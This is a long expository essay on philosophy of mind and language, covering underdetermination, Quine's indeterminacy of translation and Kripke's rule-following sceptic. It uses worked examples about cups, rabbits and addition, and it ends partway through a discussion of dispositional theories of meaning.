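# Can human behaviour pin down a single model of human concepts?

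## Concepts, models of concepts and what behaviour can show

A concept, in a sense broad enough for both philosophy and psychology, is whatever in a person's mind or abilities determines which things that person counts as, say, a cup. Observers cannot see other people's concepts directly, so they infer them from how people name things, sort objects, judge similarity and correct each other's speech. Philosophers and psychologists have long made such inferences, and AI researchers now do too. But many incompatible accounts of a person's concepts can fit the same behaviour.

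Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one incompatible theory, whether or not one of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The bill rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and several other combinations. The customer certainly bought one particular combination, but a person whose concepts are being studied may have nothing so definite in mind.

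### What "concept" has meant

Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, an item in the mind that stands for something, such as cups, and combines with other items to make thoughts. According to Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, the main reason for this view is that it explains how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts from a limited stock of parts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a description of a system's beliefs can fit what the system does even when it corresponds to nothing stored inside it. For example, an observer may reasonably describe a chess program as thinking that it should get its queen out early, although its code contains no such instruction.

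Other philosophers, many influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, identify a concept with an ability. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett argued that an inner word for "cat" would need a meaning as much as the spoken word does, so positing one leaves meaning unexplained. Defenders of representations reply that the ability also needs explaining, and that stored representations are the best available explanation.

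In another tradition, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, a concept is an abstract meaning that different people can grasp. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man but have different meanings of this kind, which is why someone can learn something new from being told that Orwell was Blair. On this view, different people may have different mental representations of the same concept. Critics object that nobody has explained how a mind grasps an abstract object.

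The choice between these views affects how much behaviour could show about concepts. If a concept is an ability to sort and infer, a full account of how someone would sort and infer leaves little about the concept to discover. If it is a stored representation, two people could give the same response in every case and still store different things. Margolis and Laurence deny that the dispute is only about the word "concept", because it reflects real disagreement about how to study the mind. Underdetermination is a problem on any of these views, though, since an observer has to work back from a limited set of responses.

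### What a model of a concept describes

The extension of a concept or word is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "cup" is the set of all cups. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho's *Categorization and Concepts* distinguishes the extension from the features people associate with a concept, and notes that the two do not always match. People often judge that whales and dolphins have many features typical of fish, such as fins and a life in the sea, but still class them as mammals.

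A model of a concept is an explicit hypothesis about its extension, the form in which the mind stores it, the process that turns the stored material into a response, or several of these. Suppose two people call exactly the same things cups. One stores a definition (a small open vessel for drinking) and checks each object against it, while the other remembers particular cups and compares new objects with them. A model of the extension alone would be the same for both people, but a model of the stored form would differ. Much of the psychology of concepts is about stored form, including the long dispute between prototype theories (people store a summary of the category) and exemplar theories (people store remembered members).

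A stored form is hard to test by itself because it produces no behaviour until some process operates on it. Medin and Rips describe an early example in *Concepts and Categories*. In 1969 Collins and Quillian proposed that memory is a hierarchy in which facts peculiar to canaries sit at one level, facts about birds in general above them, and facts about animals above those. They also made an assumption about process, that moving between levels takes time, so people should confirm that a canary is yellow faster than they confirm that it has feathers. Experiments broadly supported this prediction. Later researchers explained such timings differently. People may agree that a finch is a bird faster than they agree that an ostrich is one, because they know more that finches have in common with birds in general. That explanation needs no hierarchy and assumes very little about how memory arranges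 concepts.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in 1906. He argued that experimenters always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not which part. A psychologist whose model gets people's reaction times wrong can change either the representation or the process.

There may also be no single stored form to find. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, experiments suggest that people use different kinds of stored information about the same subject on different occasions. The encyclopedia therefore uses "concept" for the representation itself and "conceptions" for the varied information that goes with it.

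### The data

Behavioural data are observable responses, as opposed to measurements of the brain. Researchers on concepts mostly use these:

- Labels. People name an object or answer a question such as "Is this a cup?"
- Sorting and similarity judgements. People group objects, rate how alike two of them are, or pick the odd one out.
- Typicality ratings. People rate how good an example something is, and generally put canaries above penguins as examples of birds.
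- Lists of features that people write down for a category.
- Reaction times, including priming effects. People recognise "daisy" as a word faster just after seeing "tulip" than just after seeing "steel".
- Speech, including definitions, explanations and corrections of other speakers.

Labels are the most direct evidence about a concept's extension, but they still need interpreting. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the phrase "pick out" is ambiguous. It can mean the things a concept refers to or the things a person actually sorts under it, and people sometimes sort wrongly. On many current theories, what a concept refers to depends partly on facts outside the person's head. On such a theory, someone who thinks that arthritis occurs in muscles can still have a concept that refers to arthritis, along with a false belief about it, so an observer who inferred the extension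 from that person's labels would get it wrong.

### How strong is the claim?

"Behaviour underdetermines concepts" can mean several things, and they differ a lot in how worrying they are.

The claim that behaviour cannot pin down a single model may mean only that rival models fit the data collected so far. Goldstone and colleagues describe experiments that separate two such models. On one, people classify animals by their looks; on the other, they go by ancestry and internal organs. Both fit nearly all everyday naming, because things that look like skunks are nearly always skunks, so more ordinary naming data would not tell the models apart. Experimenters therefore told people about an animal that looks exactly like a raccoon but has the organs of a skunk, skunk parents and skunk young. People often called it a skunk, which fits the second model but not the first.

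A much stronger claim is that the rivals would fit all possible behaviour, meaning every response the person would give on any test anyone could devise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories "transiently" underdetermined by the evidence at hand from theories "permanently" underdetermined by all possible evidence. Statisticians use a related notion, identifiability. A family of models is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would single out one member. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) gives the more exact condition that no two settings of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) lead to the same distribution of observations.

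An online *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022) gives a minimal example of non-identifiability, the model *y* = *a* × *b* where only *y* is observable. Suppose *a* is the attention someone pays to an object's shape, *b* is the weight that shape has in the stored concept, and responses depend only on the product. Attention of 2 and weight of 3 give 6, and so do attention of 1 and weight of 6. More responses would measure the product more precisely but would not separate *a* from *b*. An independent measure of attention would separate them, so identifiability depends on the kind of data as well as the family of models. Researchers disagree about how often psychology faces this problem. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, which concerns models in which people combine prior beliefs with evidence and weigh the costs of error, disputes earlier research that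 was pessimistic about recovering those components from behaviour.

Indeterminacy is the still stronger claim that no fact of any kind makes one of the competing models correct. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* contrasts this with underdetermination. Suppose two accounts are compatible with all the same possible evidence but conflict, in that some sentence is true on one and false on the other. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact settles which account is true, and indeterminate if no fact does. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that choices between rival accounts of what words denote are indeterminate.

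Even if no behaviour could distinguish two models of a concept, there may still be a fact about which is correct. Suppose two models agree about every response a person would ever give, but one posits a stored rule and the other a stored set of memories. The brain could still contain the memories and not the rule, and observers limited to behaviour would be unable to find this out. In other cases there is no fact to find. Suppose someone has never wondered whether a soup bowl with a handle is a cup, and has no habit, inclination or community convention that would settle it. Two extensions of "cup" that differ only over this bowl conflict, yet all the facts, including those about the person's brain, behaviour and community, would favour neither.

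Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, argued that nobody can be sure in general that two models will fit all possible evidence equally well, because new instruments and methods keep changing what counts as observable. Rival models are also too easy to manufacture. For any model of a person's concept, there is another on which the person follows that model when observed and does something else when alone. Philip Kitcher responded to this sort of trick by asking for an actual rival explanation before giving up confidence in the one at hand, which seems fair. An argument from underdetermination has force when somebody has built a competing model that psychologists or philosophers could take seriously.

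A competing model must also make different claims about the world. Two models that make the same claims in different wording or coordinates are notational variants, and choosing between them is a matter of convenience. *Underdetermination in Science* illustrates this with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. A forecaster who announces 20 degrees Celsius is predicting the same temperature as one who announces 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

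Johnson's *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics* borrows a test from measurement theory for telling content from notation: a feature of a representation is real only if it appears in every acceptable version of that representation. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same change in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, does not, so "twice as hot" is a product of the scale. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal on both scales, so their equality is a fact about temperature. Similarly, a psychologist may represent concepts as points on a map, with similar concepts close together. Rotating the map changes the points' coordinates but not the distances between them.

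Johnson himself uses "notational variant" more widely, for any two theories with the same empirical consequences. The narrower definition is safer here because, under the wider one, two theories that agreed on every possible observation could not be rivals by definition, and we could not ask whether some unobservable fact favours one of them.

### Twenty containers and twelve labels

A small case makes the numbers concrete. There are 20 containers on a table, and someone has labelled 12 of them, six as "cup" and six as "not cup". Assume for now that the labels contain no mistakes and that every container is either in the extension or out of it. Before the labelling there were 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible extensions. Each of the eight unlabelled containers could still go either way, so 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 extensions fit the labels. (If one of the 12 labels might be a slip, the number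 rises to 13 × 256 = 3,328.)

If the containers are numbered by height from 1, the shortest, to 20, the tallest, the labelled cups might be 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the labelled non-cups 13, 14, 16, 17, 19 and 20. An observer who prefers simple rules might consider only rules of the form "everything up to a certain height is a cup". The cut-off must then come after container 8 and before container 13. There are five places for it, so five of the 256 extensions remain. The observer can also predict that 3 and 6 are cups and that 15 and 18 are not, although the person has labelled none of them.

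The observer cut the 256 extensions to five by preference alone, since all 251 discarded extensions agree with all 12 labels. A second observer who likes simplicity just as much might think about handles instead of height. Suppose that the six labelled cups have handles, the six labelled non-cups have none, and among the other eight containers only containers 3, 10 and 15 have them. Then "anything with a handle is a cup" also fits the labels. This rule is about as short as a rule about height, but it makes 15 a cup and 6 not a cup, the reverse of the first observer's predictions. The length of a rule also depends on the vocabulary available. Any of the 256 extensions can be a one-word rule in a language that has a word for exactly that set of containers.

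The observer could look elsewhere for evidence to support the preference. Medin and Rips describe a tradition of laboratory research, under way by the 1950s, on which rules people find easiest to learn, for example whether "red and striped" is easier than "red or striped". Such findings could justify expecting some rules more than others. But they would come from other people learning other categories, so applying them here requires the further assumption that this person's concept of a cup resembles what those people learned.

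Or the observer could argue that simpler theories are more likely to be true in general. Philosophers of science disagree about this, as Tulodziecki describes in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*. Some hold that virtues such as simplicity are signs of truth, and others that they only make a theory more convenient to use. Tulodziecki thinks such virtues can sometimes give good reasons for choosing between tied theories, but that this has to be shown case by case rather than by a general argument. For the containers, the observer would have to show why the simplicity of a rule about height is evidence of what this particular person means by "cup".

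Once the person has labelled the other eight containers, only one extension over the 20 remains, and the observer can find it without a preference. A twenty-first container would make the extension uncertain again. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Even all 20 labels would not show how the person stores the concept, since a height limit, a memorised list and a comparison with remembered cups could all produce the same answers.

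The person might also examine container 11 and have no inclination to call it a cup or to deny that it is one. The assumption that the person's concept either includes or excludes each container would then be false, and there would be no exact boundary for an observer to find. Inferring a concept from behaviour therefore raises the questions of whether the person's concept has a single right model and whether an observer can find it.

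## Translating an unknown word: Quine's "gavagai"

The observer of the twenty containers at least understood the words "cup" and "not". In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who starts without knowing any of the words. The linguist must translate a language no outsider has studied, without an interpreter or a related language to help, a task Quine called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Quine argued that the word could just as well apply to parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in their lives, and that no fact makes any one of these translations the right one.

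### The linguist's evidence

The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them, so a linguist who only listens never learns that the speaker would have accepted the other two.

That requires knowing the local words for "yes" and "no", and gestures are an unreliable guide to them. Suppose the speaker answers such questions with "Evet" or "Yok". Quine suggested repeating the speaker's remarks back as questions. People usually agree with what they have just said, so the more common answer probably means "yes". The linguist can also reply "Evet" or "Yok" to the speaker's remarks and see which reply the speaker takes more calmly.

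Agreement alone is still not enough, because the speaker may agree for reasons unrelated to what is in view. If the sentence means that somebody is away tracking a giraffe, the speaker will agree to it all day, whatever the linguist presents. The linguist therefore looks for stimulations that change the answer, as when the speaker says no to "Gavagai?" and then yes after a rabbit comes into view. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, as the class of stimulations that would prompt agreement together with the class that would prompt disagreement. He referred to stimulations rather than rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

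The stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" will not match perfectly. Local people might recognise a half-hidden rabbit by a nearby fly that the linguist doesn't know is found around rabbits. A speaker who plainly sees a rabbit's ears might still answer no to "Gavagai?", thinking the linguist wants to know whether the animal is in a position to be shot. Quine thought a sensible linguist would explain such mismatches away, and that translating the one-word sentence "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit" is an ordinary hypothesis, which further observation could support or overturn.

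His difficulty concerns "gavagai" as a term, a word that applies to things. It might apply to any of these:

- rabbits, whole animals that last for years;
- rabbit stages, brief segments of a rabbit's life;
- undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear or a leg still on the animal.

Quine added two stranger candidates, the single scattered object made up of all rabbits and the property of rabbithood. Anyone who sees a rabbit also sees a rabbit stage, rabbit parts, part of the scattered object and an instance of rabbithood. The same stimulations would therefore prompt a speaker to say yes to "Gavagai?" on every interpretation.

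### Asking whether it is the same gavagai

Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at some of its parts. A question about identity looks more promising. The linguist could point at the same rabbit in the morning and again in the afternoon and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The morning and afternoon stages are different, so a yes seems to show that a gavagai is a rabbit.

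But the linguist has to ask the question in the local language, and so must already have decided which local expression means "the same". Quine pointed out that this expression could mean "a stage of the same animal as". The speaker would then say yes about the morning and afternoon stages, although they are different stages. Similarly, if "gavagai" applies to parts, the expression could mean "part of the same animal as", and the speaker would say yes when the linguist points first to an ear and then to a foot. Asking whether there is one gavagai or two has the same problem, because the linguist must also translate the words for numbers.

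Quine called guesses of this kind analytical hypotheses. They match words and constructions across two languages, and together they make up a translation manual. The translations of plurals, articles, pronouns and "same" depend on one another, so the linguist can change one and compensate by changing others, much as a psychologist can assume a different mental representation and compensate by assuming a different process. Once the linguist has settled on a translation of "same", much more evidence seems to be available, and it is easy to forget that this evidence depends on that choice.

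### Permuting three animals

Quine did not write out a rival manual for a whole language, but he later gave an argument that doesn't need one. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) used a proxy function, a rule that assigns each object exactly one object as its proxy, with no two objects sharing a proxy. He then reinterpreted the names and predicates to match.

For example, suppose a world contains only three animals, a white rabbit named Ada, a brown rabbit named Bo and a dog named Cy, and the only chasing is Cy chasing Ada. Let the white rabbit's proxy be the brown rabbit, the brown rabbit's proxy be the dog, and the dog's proxy be the white rabbit. Each name now refers to the proxy of the animal it used to refer to, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the animals it used to apply to.

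| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" | the white rabbit | the brown rabbit |
| "Bo" | the brown rabbit | the dog |
| "Cy" | the dog | the white rabbit |
| "is a rabbit" | the white rabbit and the brown rabbit | the brown rabbit and the dog |
| "is white" | the white rabbit | the brown rabbit |
| "chases" | the dog chases the white rabbit | holds from the white rabbit to the brown rabbit |

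"Ada is a rabbit" was true because "Ada" referred to the white rabbit, one of the two things that "is a rabbit" applied to. It is still true, because "Ada" now refers to the brown rabbit, and the predicate now applies to the brown rabbit and the dog. "Cy is a rabbit" is still false, because "Cy" now refers to the white rabbit, which the predicate no longer applies to. "Cy chases Ada" is still true, and "Ada chases Cy" is still false.

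The same holds for every simple sentence of this language, because an object belonged to a predicate's old extension exactly when its proxy belongs to the new one. "Ada is the same animal as Bo" also stays false, since different animals have different proxies. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because these depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Some rabbit is white" stays true because the white rabbit, which made it true before, has a proxy, the brown rabbit, that makes it true now. "Every rabbit is white" stays false, but the exception is now the dog instead of the brown rabbit. There are six ways to pair the three animals one-to-one with proxies. One makes each animal its own proxy, and the other five give reinterpretations that pass all these tests.

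"Ada is white" can be about a brown rabbit when the speaker is looking at a white one, because "is white" now means "is the proxy of something white", and the brown rabbit is the white one's proxy. If the white rabbit rolls in mud, the sentence becomes false on both interpretations at the same moment, so the speaker's answers would fit both equally well. Quine used a proxy function that replaces every physical object with the whole universe minus that object. "Tabitha" then refers to everything in the universe except the cat Tabitha, and "cat" applies to anything that is the whole universe minus a cat, but people still say "There's a cat" on exactly the same occasions.

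This does not change an observer's predictions. One more label could rule out some of the rival extensions of "cup", but interpretations that differ only by a proxy function predict all the same answers, including the hesitant ones.

### Words and whole sentences

In all these examples, the sentence "Gavagai" still means that there is a rabbit about, and only the reference of the word changes. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference, though he later preferred the name "indeterminacy of reference". His indeterminacy of translation is a stronger thesis about whole sentences: two translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of many sentences. One manual might even give a true English sentence where the other gives a false one, as long as no stimulation would lead speakers to agree to either.

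Quine noted the irony that "gavagai" came to stand for the stronger thesis, which it does not illustrate. He had no real example, because radical translation is rare and nobody is likely to carry it out twice for the same language. He pointed instead to two artificial cases. Edwin Levy built one from measurement in non-standard geometries, and Quine found it plausible. The other, Gerald Massey's rival translation manual, swaps "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", and treats the sentences speakers volunteer as denials. Quine thought that last step gratuitous.

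The support for the stronger thesis is therefore much weaker. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argued that nobody had given a good argument for or against it, and that translation is probably indeterminate only to a small degree. He objected partly that Quine never made clear what counts as a correct translation manual. Quine sometimes appealed to success in conversation and negotiation. Bostrom imagined a program that translates German perfectly but puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. It would be extremely useful, since anybody could delete the extra words, yet every sentence it produced would have the wrong truth value. Without a more exact standard, it is hard to judge whether two very different manuals could both be correct. The argument about reference avoids this problem because its proof specifies what stays the same.

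### Why Quine said there is no fact

Quine regarded rival theories in physics as only underdetermined, because he thought reality might go beyond anything people can detect. But he said there are no facts about meaning to detect.

He based this on how people learn to speak. A child hears what others say in situations that both can observe, tries out words, and is approved or corrected. Nobody has any other access to what the words mean. Quine concluded that there is nothing more to linguistic meaning than what observable behaviour in observable circumstances can show. If two manuals fit all of that behaviour, no further fact can make only one of them correct. He thought the opposite view rested on a false picture of language, which he called the myth of a museum. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) describes it as a picture in which meanings are the exhibits, words are their labels, and changing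 languages means changing the labels.

*Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014) explains that, for Quine, to say that a foreigner's word refers to rabbits is only to say that a translation manual pairing it with our word "rabbit" works. He did not think that "refers to" names a hidden relation between a word and things in the world, about which only one manual is right. On his view, if another manual works equally well, there is no further question about what the foreigner really refers to.

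Quine agreed that English speakers know that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, but he thought this was trivial and did not count against indeterminacy. On George's reading, fluent speakers say such things without first examining any evidence. Indeterminacy arises when one person translates another, even if both speak English. We could interpret a neighbour's "rabbit" through a proxy function, although we would have no practical reason to do so.

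### Is this only ordinary underdetermination?

The best-known objection is that Quine had found only the underdetermination that affects every science, and nothing peculiar to language. Peterson (2022), in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, describes critics who accept Quine's thesis but think it harmless for this reason. Quine also treated hypotheses about a speaker's dispositions as genuine and analytical hypotheses as something less. The linguist Noam Chomsky saw no good reason for this difference. In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1969), he pointed out that investigators posit dispositions on the basis of evidence, just as they posit a grammar.

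In *Replies*, his 1968 answers to critics, Quine insisted that the indeterminacy of translation is a further problem, beyond the underdetermination of physics by evidence. He claimed that even if we accepted current physics and added every truth about nature, including the ones nobody will discover, the choice between translation manuals would still be open. The truth about nature would, however, settle the choice between rival theories in physics.

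This reply needs more support than Quine gave it. Most of his evidence concerned what speakers would say when prompted, which is only part of the truth about nature. He briefly considered the brain, allowing that a bilingual might connect the sentences of two languages through some state of the nerves. But he argued that a second bilingual could connect them differently and still speak each language exactly as the first does, differing only in how they translated. Quine took this to show that the neural connection does not fix what the sentences mean. Chomsky could reply that the two bilinguals understand the sentences differently. The example cannot decide between these readings, because they already differ over whether such inner facts count.

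Quine's data are also questionable. They consist of agreement and disagreement, and George argues that Quine never managed to say what agreement is. It has to be observable, so it cannot be a private mental act. Quine once suggested identifying it with activity in the muscle fibres, including those used in speech, but people can rarely observe one another's muscle fibres. If investigators have to interpret a noise as agreement before they have any data, dispositions are not a neutral foundation, and Chomsky's complaint is stronger.

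However, brain science might not rule out the proxies either. A neural state that occurs when a rabbit is in view also occurs when the rest of the universe surrounds that rabbit. A scientist would still need a reason to say that the state is about the rabbit and not about the rest of the universe.

### How words combine

The British philosopher Gareth Evans looked for such a reason within language, in *Identity and Predication* (1975). Suppose "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts and another local word means "white". A brown rabbit with one white foot has a white part, so speakers should accept "white gavagai" when they see it. If they accept the phrase only for rabbits that are white all over, that counts against the parts interpretation.

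A defender of Quine can say that the word we translate as "white" means "part of a white animal", but people also use that word to describe huts and clothes. "Part of a white thing" is too weak, since the toes of a brown rabbit's white foot are parts of a white thing, the foot. The defender would have to give the word one meaning when it is used with "gavagai", another when it is used with the word for huts, and so on. If "gavagai" applies to rabbits, the word can mean "white" everywhere. Evans thought this mattered because a theory of meaning, unlike a phrase book, should explain how speakers understand combinations they have never heard.

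The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related proposal in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). Quine had conceded that a linguist can identify a word for "and", because speakers accept "P and Q" just when they accept both P and Q. Fodor proposed looking at how speakers combine predicates in inferences. Suppose they accept a word for "long-eared" and a word for "short-tailed" of a gavagai, and then accept that it is both. That makes sense if the gavagai is a whole rabbit, but it is harder to explain if an ear makes the first word true and a tail makes the second one true. A Quinean can answer that the word Quine identified joins whole sentences, and that a word joining two predicates might instead mean "and belongs to the same animal as something that is".

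These arguments seriously weaken the parts interpretation. Quine's "argument from below", as Williams (2008) calls it in *Gavagai again*, requires that we can interpret a word like "rabbit" as applying to stages or parts of rabbits without much change in which sentences are true. Evans and Fodor show that such interpretations need repairs, which quickly become clumsy.

These objections are much weaker against proxy functions. A rabbit has many parts but only one proxy, so whatever was true of combinations of words remains true. If "gavagai" applies to the universe minus a rabbit, "white" can mean "the universe minus something white" beside every noun in the language. The remaining objection is that this interpretation depends on the ordinary one, because nobody can specify a rabbit's proxy without first mentioning the rabbit. One could also say, with the American philosopher David Lewis,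 that rabbits are a more natural thing to mean. Both are sensible reasons for preferring the ordinary interpretation, but they show that Quine was wrong only if such reasons reveal what a word refers to, which he denied.

### Harmless indeterminacy

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher strongly influenced by Quine, accepted the permutation argument but thought it had few consequences. In *The Inscrutability of Reference* (1979), he compared different schemes of reference to different temperature scales. In his view, a theory of a language must give the correct conditions under which the language's sentences are true. Assigning objects to words is a way to do this, and all assignments that give the right results for sentences are equally good.

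If Davidson is right, the rival assignments are notational variants, and an observer can write down "rabbits" as the extension of "gavagai" without losing anything. But "this word applies to rabbits" and "this word applies to universes minus rabbits" look like different claims. They are the same claim only if reference is nothing more than a device for interpreting whole sentences correctly. Davidson's reassurance therefore depends on an assumption very close to Quine's.

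### What children assume

Children face a problem like radical translation and solve it within a few years. Quine argued that they start with some biases, because a child must find some stimulations more alike than others before learning any words. Otherwise, a child rewarded a dozen times for saying "Red" in front of red things would be no more likely to say it of another red thing than of a blue one. But he also thought that people learn to divide the world into countable things through the grammar of articles, plurals and words like "same".

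Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke tested this idea in three experiments published in 1991. They showed two-year-olds an unfamiliar solid object, such as a T-shaped piece of plumbing, and gave it a made-up name like "blicket". The children then had to pick the blicket from two displays, one with an object of the same shape in a different material and the other with three pieces of the original material. In other trials, the researchers named a non-solid substance arranged in a particular shape, and the children chose between a new substance in that shape and the original substance in a different arrangement.

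With solid objects, the children went by shape and number and chose the new T. With substances, they ignored both and chose the same stuff. Children who hardly used the grammar that separates countable things from stuff ("a cup" as opposed to "some water") responded in the same way as those who used it more. Introducing the word with grammar that gave a clue also made no difference. In the third experiment, the children chose without hearing any name, and the pattern was different, so the bias seems to be specific to learning words rather than a general preference for shape.

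Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner compared American and Japanese children in 1997. Japanese grammar does not distinguish countable nouns from other nouns as English grammar does. Two-year-olds in both countries nevertheless applied the name of a complex object to other objects of the same shape. With simple solid lumps, the American children relied more on shape than the Japanese children did. Language seems to adjust a distinction between objects and substances that children already make.

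Psychologists use the term "whole-object assumption" for the expectation that a new word names a whole thing and not one of its parts. Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel reported in 1988 that three- and four-year-olds usually took a new word to name the whole object if they had no name for it yet. If they already knew the object's name, they more often took the new word to name a part, so children can override the assumption.

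This evidence gives the linguist better grounds for choosing "rabbit". Quine knew that linguists prefer to pair short words with conspicuous whole things, and he thought this acceptable as long as nobody mistook the preference for a law of how people speak. The experiments suggest that this preference reflects how people learn, though the linguist must assume that children in the unknown community resemble those in the laboratory. Shared biases also explain how children who hear different examples come to use a word in much the same way.

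The experiments do not exclude Quine's alternatives, however. The three pieces in the plumbing experiment were detached, whereas his rabbit parts were still on the rabbit. The new T is a whole object, but it also has undetached parts and passes through stages, so a child who took "blicket" to apply to either of those would have chosen the same display. To conclude that the child means whole objects, we have to add a psychological explanation, such as that children notice and track whole bodies before they can talk and attach their first nouns to those. This is plausible, and Chomsky would treat it like any other well-supported scientific hypothesis. Quine accepted something close to it, writing that people pick out bodies first because of innate perceptual similarities. He still maintained that we could reinterpret every word for a body through its proxy, although we would gain nothing by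 it.

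## Knowing one's own meaning: Kripke's "plus" and "quus"

Quine's linguist had to work from other people's behaviour. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke described a sceptic who challenges even a speaker's claim to know what she herself means. Kripke drew the sceptic's argument from Wittgenstein's later writings but suspected that Wittgenstein would not have approved of his version, so philosophers often credit it to an imaginary author called "Kripkenstein".

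### Asking for 68 + 57

Suppose that Jones has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. (Everybody has some such limit, because nobody can have added every number there is.) A friend asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He knows that the sum of the two numbers is 125. His claim is about her word "plus", by which he suggests she has always meant a different function, quus:

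- if *x* and *y* are both below 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*;
- otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

So 12 quus 10 is 22 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as with plus. Every answer Jones has ever given fits both functions. If she meant quus and wants to go on using the word as before, the answer to the new question is 5.

The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but he asks Jones what fact about her makes it false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, he lets her remember everything perfectly and cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. Quine allowed only observable behaviour in the case of "gavagai". If Jones still cannot find the fact, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one, so his conclusion is indeterminacy and not just underdetermination. He asks about her past meaning because the two of them need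 words that have a meaning now in order to talk. But if nothing made "plus" mean plus last year, the same is true today.

A good answer would have to pick out plus rather than quus, and also show why Jones should say 125 if she wants to keep to her earlier meaning.

### Instructions and feelings

Jones cannot say that she once told herself to answer 125, because she had never thought about this sum. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes the passage in which Kripke concedes this and adds that he had given himself only finitely many examples.

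Jones may, however, have given herself a general instruction for adding *x* and *y*: count out *x* marbles in one heap and *y* in another, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she could have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the result is 5 when the heap was made by joining two others, at least one of them with 57 or more marbles. Jones has never joined heaps that large, so her past counting was also quounting. On that reading, her instruction gives 5 for 68 and 57. If she explains "count" by a further instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret that one too.

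An inner experience does not help either. Suppose Jones has had a distinctive feeling every time she added. The feeling could accompany an answer of 5 as easily as an answer of 125, so she cannot use it to decide which to give. A mental picture of two heaps merging is no better, since someone who quounts could have the same picture.

Jones might object that plus is simpler than quus. An observer of her behaviour could reasonably prefer the simpler hypothesis, as the observer of the twenty containers preferred a rule about height. But preferring simple hypotheses is useful only if there is a fact about what Jones means, and the sceptic denies that there is one. It is also odd to think that Jones needs a hypothesis, since she seems to know what she means by "plus" without comparing explanations of her past answers.

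### What Jones would have said

What Jones was disposed to say is a more promising candidate. A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, Jones was disposed last year to answer 125 to 68 + 57, although nobody asked him. According to the dispositional theory, to mean plus is to be disposed to answer questions of the form "*x* + *y*" with the sum. The theory rules out quus, because a person who meant quus would have been disposed to answer 5.

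Kripke raised three objections. The first is that human dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* defines "skaddition" as a function that gives the sum when the numbers are small enough for her to have a disposition to add them, and 5 otherwise. Her dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition.

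The second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means plus and gets the sum wrong. But if his dispositions fix his meaning, he means a function that gives 28 for these numbers, and he has made no mistake.

Kripke thought the third objection the most basic. A disposition concerns what Jones would say, whereas the fact that she means plus is supposed to settle what she should say. Some later philosophers hold that meaning by itself creates such obligations. Others, such as Anandi Hattiangadi, hold that it only makes answers correct or incorrect, and that Jones ought to give the correct one only if she wants to speak truly. If Hattiangadi is right, the third objection is much weaker, but the first two remain, since a dispositional theory must still sort correct answers from incorrect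 ones.

### Better dispositions

One repair is to consider what Jones would say under ideal conditions, with a vastly larger brain and enough time. Kripke replied that nobody knows what she would say then. She might go mad, or start to answer in a quus-like way. We could stipulate that she would carry out her intentions regarding "plus", but that assumes she has a definite intention, which the sceptic disputes.

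The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that an ordinary glass is disposed to break in endless places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri. Perhaps Jones's dispositions also extend to numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to handle such numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say she can do that now.

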